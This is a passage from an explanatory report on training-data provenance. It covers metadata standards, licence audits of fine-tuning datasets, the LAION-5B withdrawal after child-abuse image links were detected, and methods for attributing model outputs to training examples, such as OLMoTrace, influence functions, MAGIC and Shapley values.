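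A complete licence field does not show who owns the data, either. One team in the earlier review gave its dataset no licence because it could not identify all the copyright owners of the images it had gathered from Flickr and other sites. A check for missing fields would flag that dataset but not MineDojo, a dataset about the game Minecraft that applied new licences to a collection including material from YouTube and Reddit.

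Of the 155 reviewers who answered a survey, 69% found the automatic metadata reports useful, though the respondents were a small and possibly unrepresentative share of the track's 2,680 reviewers. Eleven percent of respondents had relied on the papers without looking at the datasets directly.

Because so few authors had used the responsible-AI fields voluntarily, NeurIPS made some of them compulsory in 2026 (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). An early version of the guidelines listed 20 fields. The later version requires eight, including PROV's *wasDerivedFrom* and *wasGeneratedBy*. One required field must list uses to avoid, which Rondina and colleagues found on almost no dataset pages. The shorter list has no field for a maintenance plan, and it puts collection, cleaning and labelling together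 under *wasGeneratedBy*.

Reviewers check that the answers are present, and an author who leaves them out risks rejection. But as with the biologists' sample records, an answer can be present and still wrong. Vonderhaar and colleagues tested a way of storing a provenance record inside an image file so that the two stay together. Their sample picture shows two dogs in a park, but its name in the record is "image_of_person".

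### Automatic fields and human answers

The hosting sites fill in only the core fields, and the authors have to write the rest.

| Information | Who or what supplies it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| File names, formats and checksums | Software, from the files | A checksum becomes outdated when someone changes the file |
| Column names and types | Software, from the contents | The software misreads an unusual format |
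| Description and licence | The author, often through the site's form | The author leaves the field empty or has no right to grant the licence |
| Limitations, biases, suitable uses and social impact | The author | The answer is vague or self-serving |
| Source datasets, collection, cleaning and labelling | The author, or a log if the pipeline kept one | Nobody recorded the step |

Even the fields that hosting sites fill in automatically contain errors. *Croissant Baker* describes records from these sites that list a date and time as only a date, or identification numbers as text. For some medical signals and satellite images, the sites produced no description of the structure. A site can also describe only data it has received, which rules out many hospital records.

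*Croissant Baker* presents a tool that runs on the owner's computer instead. The tool described a hospital database of nearly 10 GB in about 13 seconds, whereas writing a record by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes even for an ordinary dataset. In a test on 25 datasets from the 2025 NeurIPS track, it produced valid records for 24, and its column types matched the submitted ones in 97.9% of 235 fields. Hosting sites probably generated many of the submitted records, so the match rate partly measures how often two programs agree, and both could be wrong. People supply the descriptions and intended uses, or review a language model's answers.

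### Why there are so many standards

Croissant has several competitors that partly overlap with it. SPDX began as a format for listing the components of a piece of software and their licences. Its 2024 version added a dataset profile, with fields such as collection process, known bias and sensitive personal information. The same year, the Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published provenance standards for data that businesses buy or share. FAIR4ML extends schema.org to describe trained models, including their tasks and test results. *A Survey on Metadata for Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, by Gesese, Chen and colleagues, compared eleven standards, including Croissant and FAIR4ML, and found that none met all its requirements.

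The company might therefore need a Croissant record for researchers, an SPDX record for customers who buy its software and a third record for business partners. If it removed the pruning text, it would have to update all three.

Digital librarians had also kept inventing formats for the same job, describing how the parts of a digital object fit together, such as the page images of a scanned diary. McDonough (2018) asks why in *Structural Metadata & Standardization Failures*. McDonough wrote one of these formats for the Making of America II project, and admits to "wholesale copying" of its structure from the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), an older standard for scholarly texts.

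The project had reasons not to adopt TEI. Research funders pay for new things, and a library that has produced a new standard is better placed to win its next grant. Several libraries also had their own formats, so choosing one would have meant favoring one library over the others.

Libraries soon wanted to describe sound and video as well, to record other details more freely, and to have a say in the format, which five institutions had controlled. This led to METS, a successor with its own governance. Space agencies later considered METS but found it too loose and too hard to match to their own model of an archive, so they made XFDU, which copied parts of METS. A fourth group wanted to publish collections on the open web as linked data, which none of these formats suited, so it created OAI-ORE.

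The explanation rests on four cases told by someone who took part in some of them, but it is persuasive because each decision made sense for the people who made it. If McDonough is right, asking everyone to use one standard will achieve little while their funders, users and existing systems differ. SPDX and the Data and Trust Alliance also serve different users from Croissant, though that alone does not show why their makers started from scratch.

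METS also shows the risk of flexibility. Libraries could adopt it without changing much, and many did, but tests of exchanging METS files between institutions gave poor results. McDonough suspects that libraries had little need to exchange such files. Croissant has an advantage because developers do need to load other people's datasets. Its designers also avoided some reinvention by building on schema.org and PROV. But its provenance fields are nearly as flexible as METS, so two companies' correct records may differ greatly in detail, as with PROV alone.

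### What mapping loses

An organisation can convert records from one standard to another using a crosswalk, a table of which fields correspond. Some matches are simple. Gesese and colleagues give the example of "author" in schema.org and "creator" in DataCite, a standard for citing research data. Others involve different levels of detail. If one record gives a model's name as LLaMA-7B and the other standard records only the family, LLaMA, the conversion loses the size. Two fields may also have the same name but different meanings. For example, "accuracy" can refer to several kinds of test.

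A newer format for crosswalks, SSSOM, lets people state whether a match is exact or approximate and how confident they are in it. This warns users about a loss but does not prevent it. Experts still have to make most of the careful matches by hand.

Labou, Pennington and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Enhanced Reusability*, built a crosswalk for eight data repositories as they stood in December 2021. General repositories such as Zenodo covered permanent identifiers, licences and links to related work well. Machine learning repositories recorded more about the number of rows and columns and the data's intended task. A record moved from one kind to the other would therefore lose some details and lack others that the new repository expected.

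Provenance is easy to lose this way. Harvard Dataverse had a field for related works but did not record how each was related to the dataset. If someone converted PROV's *wasDerivedFrom* into an entry in that field, a reader would see that two datasets were connected, but not that one came from the other. Similarly, a standard that describes only whole datasets cannot record the link between the gardener's page and the reprint. The company should keep its most detailed record as the original and generate the simpler ones from it, because it cannot rebuild the detailed record from the simpler ones.

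## Auditing training data after the fact: the Data Provenance Initiative and LAION-5B

Many datasets that developers already use have no detailed record, so others have had to reconstruct their histories from papers, web pages and the data itself. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has done this for nearly 4,000 datasets.

### Tracing 1,858 datasets by hand

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's first audit, which machine learning researchers and lawyers carried out together. The audit covered 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model further on examples of the tasks they want it to do. The datasets came from 44 collections, the bundles in which people usually download them. One of these, the Flan Collection, contains 450 datasets.

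The annotators established each dataset's licence in five steps.

1. They gathered every licence that anyone had reported for the dataset, whether in the collection or on sites such as GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code.
2. They looked for a licence that the dataset's makers had given to the data itself, as opposed to the code published with it. A label on Hugging Face counted only if the makers had put it there.
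3. They recorded the type of licence, or "unspecified" if they found none.
4. They noted whether the licence limited the data to non-commercial or academic use, whether users had to credit the source, and whether adapted versions had to carry the same licence, a condition called share-alike. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.
5. They added facts that company lawyers also consider, such as who made the dataset and how widely others use it.

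Volunteers also read about 500 papers to find out where the text originally came from. This was a rough, manual form of where-provenance for whole datasets instead of single values.

SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, shows why they had to go back that far. Its makers took paragraphs from 539 Wikipedia articles and paid crowd workers to write more than 100,000 questions about them. The makers can license the questions, but Wikipedia's contributors set the terms for the paragraphs. A developer who gets SQuAD as one of several hundred datasets in a collection may see neither set of terms.

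The annotators found a licence for 69% of the datasets, while each of the three sites showed one for only about 30%.

| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site shows no licence | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Site agrees with the annotators on permitted use | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Site is more permissive than the annotators' finding | 29% | 27% | 16% |
| – because it shows nothing where a restriction applies | 374 datasets | 217 datasets | 256 datasets |
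| – because it shows a licence that is too permissive | 170 datasets | 288 datasets | 40 datasets |

The last two rows, calculated from the paper's full counts, separate missing licence labels from wrong ones, which Mahari and colleagues combine. A cautious developer will not treat a missing label as permission, so that developer mostly just loses some usable data. A wrong label is more likely to lead someone to break a licence, and wrong labels were most common on Hugging Face. Mahari and colleagues think that contributors often mistook the licence on a dataset's code for a licence on the data.

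Some of the disagreement depends on the annotators' decision to count OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence. The terms forbid people to use the output of OpenAI's models to develop competing models. Lawyers dispute whether the terms bind someone who merely downloads a dataset that another person generated.

The audit also relied on what dataset makers declared, so it could miss an invalid licence, such as one the reprinting site gave to the gardener's text.

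### How Wikipedia's licence disappears

Licences continue to get lost after a dataset is published. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 232,270 chains, each made up of a dataset on Hugging Face, a model trained on it and a GitHub application that uses the model. The Wikipedia dataset is labelled with two kinds of licence that require people to pass on the same terms. Of the 4,849 chains that start with it, only 86 (1.8%) still have both labels at the end.

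Dataset licence terms are lost through two ordinary decisions. A developer trains a model on Wikipedia and other datasets, then releases it under a permissive licence such as Apache-2.0, which allows almost any use. Someone else builds an application with the model and checks only the model's own licence label. For example, 1,656 applications use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is labelled Apache-2.0. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms.

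Among the chains in which every item had a known licence, permissive licences carried through from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while each restrictive type did so less than 7% of the time. Part of this gap is probably coincidence, because developers give most of their software permissive licences anyway, so an application's label can match its dataset's by chance. A missing label also does not prove that anyone broke the licence. Many of these conditions depend on whether a trained model is a derivative of its training data, which courts have not settled. But a company has to know that a condition existed before it can take legal advice on the question.

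A copied dataset can also carry a licence that nobody had the right to grant. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the permissive MIT licence until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. In a case against Anthropic, a US court later held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, so the origin of the copies mattered legally. Jewitt and colleagues report that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and that the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

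Permissive licences generally require anyone who passes on the work to include the licence text and a copyright notice, but even datasets with genuine permissive licences often lack them. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 1,015 datasets with permissive labels and found that 96.5% lacked the licence text. Only 2.3% had both the text and the notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications on GitHub. Dataset makers have adopted the labels without the conventions and checking tools that software developers have had for decades.

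### Restrictions in the sources

The Data Provenance Initiative's later audits examined the terms of the websites and models that supplied the content, as well as the datasets' own licences. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) covered 3,916 datasets, including those from the first audit.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
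| Datasets | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| Content with a non-commercial dataset licence | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Content with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Content whose dataset licence conflicts with its sources' terms | 79% | 55% | 65% |

The percentages refer to the amount of text or the hours of recording. For text, the restriction often applies because a language model generated some of the examples. For speech and video, it often applies because the recordings came from YouTube, which supplied 69% of the speech and 71% of the video. YouTube's terms prohibit outsiders from crawling the site, even for videos whose owners chose a permissive licence.

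The 99.8% figure counts content as restricted if any of its sources is, so it can include a large body of text that is itself unrestricted. When Longpre and colleagues assessed text datasets individually instead of as whole collections, they found 75% more text with a commercial licence. Most collections did not publish the information a developer would need to separate that text from the rest.

The other audit, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), studied 14,000 web domains behind three large public training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 were the domains that contributed the most text, and 10,000 were a random sample. For each domain, the researchers retrieved monthly copies, from January 2016 to April 2024, of its terms of service and its robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner asks crawlers to stay away from some or all pages. The copies came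 from the Wayback Machine, a public web archive.

In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three datasets came from sites whose robots.txt fully blocked at least one AI-related crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5–7%. Among the largest domains, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and for news sites it reached nearly 45%. In the largest C4 domains, site owners barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of the text, Anthropic's from 13.3% and Meta's from 4.1%. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4 and often conflicted with the same site's robots.txt.

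These figures describe what site owners wanted in 2024, but C4 contains pages collected in April 2019. A crawler that obeyed every robots.txt file at the time could have gathered text that is now restricted. The company would need to keep the site's robots.txt and terms as they were on 3 March to show whether it had permission to copy the gardener's page. An outsider checking later would depend on the archive having saved a copy near that date, and Longpre and colleagues found gaps in the archive.

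### LAION-5B and its reissue

LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in 2022. It was a list of about 5.85 billion image addresses with captions, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The list did not include the images themselves, so anyone who wanted to train on them had to download them from the original sites. Researchers at Stability AI trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on a subset of LAION-5B, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026).

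*LAION-5B* (2022) explains that people could search the dataset for pictures of themselves and ask LAION to remove the links. The pictures would stay online unless the host deleted them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes someone who found their own leaked medical records by searching the dataset. One of the dataset's creators replied that the hosting website was responsible.

In September 2023, after an outside tip, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began checking whether any of the image addresses in LAION-5B led to images of child sexual abuse. As *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes, he mainly used software that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The researchers did not view the images, and a Canadian child protection charity confirmed matches where it could.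 The researchers examined more than 32 million entries and validated 1,008 images, which they called a significant undercount, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). About 30% of the addresses they checked no longer worked.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and published a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations and Stanford, including the 1,008. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead, but the limit applies only to images those organisations already knew about.

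LAION could do this without opening any of the links because it already had a hash of every image. It had computed the hashes in early 2023 to stop anyone from secretly replacing the linked images. Without the hashes, it would have had to download billions of images again, and many had disappeared.

### Does openness expose only the open?

Thiel told Hendrix (2023, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*) that the analysis was possible only because the training data was public. A company that scraped the same sites but kept its list private might well have collected the same images, and no outsider could have checked. LAION had to withdraw its dataset, and both LAION and Stability AI also faced lawsuits over copyrighted pictures in the dataset.

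The licence audits have a similar bias. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, so Jewitt and colleagues could trace only those models. They do not know whether developers who disclose their data follow licences better or worse than the rest.

Developers have a reason to stop publishing lists of their training data if doing so brings scrutiny. Mahari and colleagues name copyright scrutiny as one cause of the decline in documentation, and Thiel observed that newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training. Neither observation proves that audits made developers more secretive, because companies also hide their data from competitors.

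In 2025 Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of items of suspected child abuse material that it had found in data collected for its AI models, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). A closed dataset can therefore have the same fault as LAION-5B, but it does not necessarily go unchecked, since Amazon searched its own data and removed the material before training.

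The bigger difference was that each match in LAION-5B came with a web address, so the Stanford researchers could report it to child protection organisations, which work to get such images taken down. Child safety officials said Amazon had not told them where its material came from, which could hinder the police. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned in 2024 that its reports would not contain enough information to act on (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). Outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon never recorded the sources or chose not to share them.

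Secrecy does not always protect a company from lawsuits either. Authors sued Anthropic even though it had not published the list of books it later settled over. But lawsuits are slow, and someone has to suspect a problem before bringing one.

Publishing a dataset also does not guarantee that anyone will check it. NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity, had been available since June 2019. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that more than 250 academic works had used or cited it by the time the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 120 images of known victims in it. Most researchers cannot legally search for child sexual abuse images, so a public dataset may have thousands of users, none of whom can check it.

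### The harm a public index can do

LAION argues that openness is also the safest approach, because anyone can inspect a public dataset and help improve it. But a public list that includes links to abuse images helps people find them, and LAION cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), Thiel accepts open-source principles in general but thought this dataset should have stayed within a research project unless its makers took much more care. Withdrawing the list also did not change the models that developers had already trained on it, though Stability AI said it had filtered the data before training.

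Datasets like this usually have a public change log, which is normally good provenance practice. But Thiel pointed out to Hendrix that a log of the removed links would be a directory of abuse images. LAION therefore made the record less precise by removing tens of millions of other entries at the same time, chosen by filters for sexual content and suspicious captions. People with an old copy can delete every entry missing from the new version without learning which few links led to illegal images.

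LAION also complained that it learned of the findings from a journalist one day before Stanford published them, although the researchers had known about the links for weeks or months. People who find security flaws in software usually tell its makers first, and doing the same here would have let LAION withdraw the list sooner. The researchers had been reporting the links to child protection organisations, which could get the images themselves removed.

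LAION now asks people to give their affiliation and agree to research use before they can download the new version. This makes casual misuse harder while still letting outside researchers examine the data. A company with a closed dataset could let an independent body run the same fingerprint checks in private, because Thiel's method required access to the addresses but did not require them to be public. Few companies are likely to invite such a check without a legal duty to disclose, and other researchers could not repeat it. The gardener would also have to trust the auditor to look for the pruning page, instead of searching a public list for it.

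## Tracing a model's output to its training data

An auditor who finds the pruning text in the company's complete training set still doesn't know whether it affected the model's advice about apple trees. Database lineage can't show this because training, unlike a query, which keeps records separate, uses nearly every example to adjust the same set of numbers.

### Why lineage returns the whole dataset

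A small hypothetical model estimates how many hours a pruning job will take by multiplying the number of trees by a single learned number, the slope. To learn the slope from four past jobs, the software multiplies trees by hours for each job, adds the results to get 28, and divides by the sum of the squared tree counts, 10. The best-fitting slope is 2.8 hours per tree.

| Job | Trees | Hours | Slope after removing the job and recomputing | Slope estimated by an influence function (explained below) |
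|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 3.33 | 3.12 |
| D | 2 | 8 | 2.00 | 2.32 |

A database query for jobs that took more than five hours returns job D, and the lineage of that result is job D alone. The lineage of the slope is all four jobs, because removing any of them changes it. Every estimate uses the slope, so they all have the same lineage. That lineage is correct, but it doesn't show that job D matters far more than job B.

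With this model, a program can still remove job D by subtracting its share from both sums: (28 − 16) ÷ (10 − 4) = 2. A large language model has no such formula. Its training software starts with random weights, the numbers it will adjust. It takes a small batch of examples, calculates how much the error on them would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), and shifts all the weights a little to reduce the error. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

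Each training update starts from weights that all the earlier batches have changed. The effect of the pruning text depends on what the model trained on before it, and the text changes the effect of everything the model trains on afterward. Its contribution to the final weights is therefore not a separate term that can be subtracted.

### Deleting examples from simple models

For some simple models, provenance can follow the data through training. Wu, Tannen and Davidson (2020), in *PrIU*, extended how-provenance, which Tannen had helped to invent, from database queries to the arithmetic of training. Each training example has its own symbol, and the polynomials now multiply lists of numbers. In their illustration, the weights of a model are:

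w = p²q · u + qr⁴ · v + ps · z

Here p, q, r and s stand for training examples, and u, v and z are lists of numbers. Deletion propagation works as it does in a database. Setting r to 0 and the other symbols to 1 leaves u + z, the weights without example r.

The method covers linear regression, which includes the pruning model, and logistic regression, which turns a similar weighted sum into a probability. The algebra allows only addition and multiplication, so for logistic regression PrIU replaces a curve with a million short straight lines. During the original training, it saves certain sums for each batch rather than the full polynomials. To delete examples, it subtracts their share from those sums and repeats the updates.

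When fewer than 1% of the examples were deleted, this method was up to about 100 times faster than retraining for linear regression and up to 23 times faster for logistic regression. The updated models matched the accuracy of retrained ones even when 20% of the data was deleted. These times exclude the earlier work of saving the sums. The method also did less well with many features. On a set of small images, it was 2.6 times faster than retraining but used about 34 times as much memory, and on a text dataset it cut the time by only about 10%. Even the image model was a logistic regression, so these results don't carry over directly to neural networks.

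### Searching for matching text

For large models, researchers have two partial substitutes for lineage. They can search for sources that match or support an output, which *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls corroborative attribution, or for the training examples that caused it, which the paper calls contributive attribution.

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a corroborative system that compares an OLMo language model's answer word for word with the model's training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all of this data. For the largest model, it consists of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

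Reading all of this for every answer would take far too long, so the system uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A program can find a phrase the way a person finds a word in a dictionary, by checking the middle entry and repeatedly halving the part left to search. About 40 halvings are enough for a trillion tokens. The system works in five steps.

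1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear verbatim in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or begin or end partway through a word.
2. It keeps the stretches that are least likely to occur by chance, given how common their words are. For an answer of 460 tokens it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
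4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the user's question and the model's answer. The ranking formula, BM25, is a standard one for search engines.

The first three steps, which require the most computing, took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer across 98 answers. GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant to the conversation.

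Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting a retrieved document as a cause of the model's answer or as evidence that the answer is true. In one of their examples, a model's story in the style of Tolkien contains the words "I'm going on an adventure", which OLMoTrace also found in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model may have learned the phrase from the fan fiction, learned it from another document, or put it together from common words.

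OLMoTrace's result resembles where-provenance, since it points from a piece of output to a place in the source data. But where-provenance follows copying that the query carried out, while OLMoTrace only compares the two texts afterwards. OLMoTrace also misses text copied with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a match into shorter pieces that many documents shared, so for passages of more than 15 tokens the true source no longer ranked first.

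The gardener could have solved the original problem by searching the same kind of index for a sentence from the pruning page instead of its web address. The search would have found the reprint in seconds, even without a record of the deduplication step, but it could not have shown that the company had also collected the gardener's own copy and discarded it.

### Estimating what an example changed

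Influence functions are a contributive method. They estimate how a model's error on a question would change if the model had trained without a certain example. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula for the influence of a training example z on a question q:

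influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and ∇L is its gradient. H, the Hessian, describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. From right to left in the formula, ∇L(z) is the example's pull on the weights, H⁻¹ converts that pull into how the weights would shift if the example were removed, and ∇L(q) converts that shift into a change in the error on the question. A positive score means the error would rise without the example, so the example helped.

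In the pruning model, job D took 8 hours, but the slope of 2.8 predicts 5.6. Multiplying the difference of 2.4 by the two trees gives a pull of 4.8, and dividing that by the curvature of 10 gives an estimated shift of 0.48. The estimated slope without job D is therefore 2.32, but the actual slope is 2.00. The estimate is off because the formula assumes that removing a job leaves the curvature unchanged, and job D supplies 4 of the 10. For jobs A and B, which supply only 1 each, the estimates are almost exact.

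The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so for a model with a billion weights it would have a billion billion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied one to models with up to 52 billion weights. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the error further, but developers usually stop training before then.

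### Testing the estimates by retraining

The most direct test of an attribution method is to remove random groups of training examples, retrain the model each time, and compare the actual changes in error with the ones the method predicted. Researchers report the result as a rank correlation, which is 1 if the method puts the changes in the right order and about 0 if its order is random. Few researchers have enough compute to run many such tests. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports using about 5,700 GPU-hours on them.

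Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions did poorly in most of the settings they tested. They attributed this to the approximations and unfinished training, but also to the definition of influence functions, since a change in a model's weights does not necessarily produce a matching change in its behaviour.

The best results since then come from calculating the influence exactly. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) work backwards through every step of a training run, adding up each example's contribution. When they removed a random 1% of the data used to fine-tune a language model with 2 billion weights, the correlation was 0.97, while two leading older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC predicts how one model would have changed, not the average of many models trained on the same data. That suits a complaint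 about a particular model, but the company that trained it must be able to reproduce the run exactly, including the order of the batches.

Training a model from scratch is harder to analyse than fine-tuning. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to small models that learned arithmetic from a mixture of web pages and exercises. Over a full run of about 30,000 steps, the numbers in the calculation grew so large that the computer could not represent 45% of the scores. Limiting this growth produced usable numbers but poor predictions, whereas predictions over stretches of 100 steps were good.

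| Method | What the researchers analysed | Weights in the model | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Fine-tuning | 2 billion | 0.97 |
| MAGIC | 100-step stretches of training from scratch | 152 million | 0.86–0.99 |
| MAGIC | A full run from scratch | 86 million | 0.17–0.22 |
| STRIDE | A full run from scratch | 1.38 billion | 0.17 |

The tests removed different amounts of data, so small differences between the rows mean little. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) introduced STRIDE, which avoids gradients. It learns small adjustments to a finished model's internal activity, each imitating the effect of training on a certain group of examples. It then identifies the individual examples that best explain the results. STRIDE took under ten hours on the largest model, and its score of 0.17 was still better than any rival's at that size.

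Another obstacle is that MAGIC needs three to five times as much computing for each question as training the model once. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by analysing weighted mixtures of questions and estimating the individual answers from them, but its largest model had only 92 million weights.

### What the highest-scoring texts contain

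Other researchers have tested whether influential texts contain what the model learned from them. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that supported certain facts or points of grammar. They kept the cases that only the original models had learned and examined the ten most influential sentences for each. For facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", at most 35% of those sentences mentioned both the place and the country. For the model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds mentioned only one. These sentences may still have helped, because a model can learn that "Paris" is a likely answer without learning why.

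Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model made-up facts, so they knew exactly which documents it had learned each one from. TRAK, a leading method, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but under 10% when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents. BM25, which only compares words, did well throughout, partly because the made-up facts contained unusual names.

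Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how these methods score a document. The methods average over all its words, although only a few state the fact. The standard measure of error also gives little weight to words the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives the right word a probability of 99%, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be with the log-odds, an alternative measure. Using the log-odds and counting only each document's highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

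Word searches often find the text that states a fact more reliably than influence methods do. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found this with a model of 8 billion weights. But finding the text does not establish that it affected the model's output. Dagli and colleagues planted copies of maths problems in a model's training data, then searched for them with a program that measures text similarity. The program found 90% of the copies that the model had memorised and 94% of those it had not.

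### Shapley values and data preparation

An influence function approximates an example's leave-one-out value, which is how much the model's output would change if the model were trained without that example. This works badly for duplicates. Suppose the company had kept both the gardener's page and the reprint, and that the model gives good pruning advice if it has trained on either. Removing either copy alone doesn't change the advice, so each has a value of zero, although removing both would ruin the advice.

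The Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work, handles this better. It averages what an example adds to every possible group of the other examples. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) gives a definition equivalent to this one:

value of i = (1/n) × the sum, over all groups S without i, of [v(S with i) − v(S)] ÷ (number of groups the same size as S)

Here n is the number of examples and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on group S. If good pruning advice is worth 1, the gardener's page adds 1 to an empty group and 0 to a group that already has the reprint. The page and the reprint therefore each have a value of a half. The calculation divides the credit equally because it uses no information about who wrote the text or who had permission to use it.

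An exact calculation requires training a model on every possible group, which means 16 models for the four pruning jobs and more than a trillion for 40 jobs. A common shortcut adds examples in random orders and stops when further ones make almost no difference, but even this requires a lot of training. In *Data Shapley* (2019), Ghorbani and Zou point out that the value depends on the learning method, the performance measure and the rest of the data. They do not propose setting people's pay exactly by this value.

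*Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao et al., 2022) combines Shapley values with database provenance. Developers usually want to know the value of an original record, but the model trains on rows that joins and filters produce from it. If a table of websites lists the gardener's site under "cookery", joining it to the table of pages puts the wrong topic on every page from that site. The paper's system, DataScope, uses provenance polynomials to connect each original record to all the training rows that depend on it, so it can attribute the damage to the one faulty record.

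To make the calculation practical, DataScope replaces the real model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item by looking up the most similar training examples. Each prediction then depends on a few identifiable records, much like a query result. DataScope ran up to 10,000 times faster than methods that sample random orders, and found faulty data about as well or better. But strictly speaking, the values describe the nearest-neighbour classifier, not the real model, so they are more suitable for finding errors than for deciding what a contributor to a language model is owed.

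### Disputes over copying, credit and withdrawal

In a dispute over copying, a text search of the full training data can establish that a work was in it. A long, unusual match between the work and the model's output is also good evidence that the model reproduced the work, though it does not settle whether the copying was lawful. A short match is weak evidence, and the lack of a match does not rule out that the model paraphrased the work.

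A complainant also needs the model's outputs. Darapaneni and colleagues report that in May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output logs, including those users had deleted, after the plaintiffs argued that the logs were evidence of the model reproducing their work. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) suggests that hidden watermarks in images could help, because traces of one in a generated image would be strong evidence that the developer had trained on the watermarked original.

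Credit is harder to assign because it requires knowing how much each work influenced an output. *Content ARCs* (2025) discusses paying creators according to that influence, but notes that several existing techniques measure only visual similarity and that nobody has scaled causal methods to billions of items. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that wrong influence scores could lead to unfair payments and unwarranted blame. With a correlation of 0.17, payment for a single page would be close to arbitrary.

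A score that is accurate for one training run might not hold for the next. Lee and colleagues found that the ranking of individual blocks of text in one run had almost no relation to the ranking in another. Patterns for whole types of data did carry over, so the case for crediting a large collection is stronger than the case for crediting a single page. These patterns still need careful interpretation. Worked examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and their average score was near zero. Yet after the researchers removed a large set of them, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random removal of the same size.

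If the pruning text is withdrawn, a text search can find the copies that the company has to delete from its dataset. PrIU can then update a simple model to reflect the deletion, but an influence score does not remove the text's effect from a large model. Nor does a score near zero prove that the model never used the text, since a duplicate can hide its effect. To be sure that a large model has not learned from the text, the company has to retrain the model without any copy of it.

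The retrained model might still give the same advice, because many other gardeners have written about when to prune an apple tree. Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts they tested. After they removed the sentences that linked the two halves of each fact, and many that mentioned only one half, the new model still learned all but 261 of them. Their filter probably missed some sentences, but a model can also learn a fact from indirect evidence.

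## Laws that require records of training data

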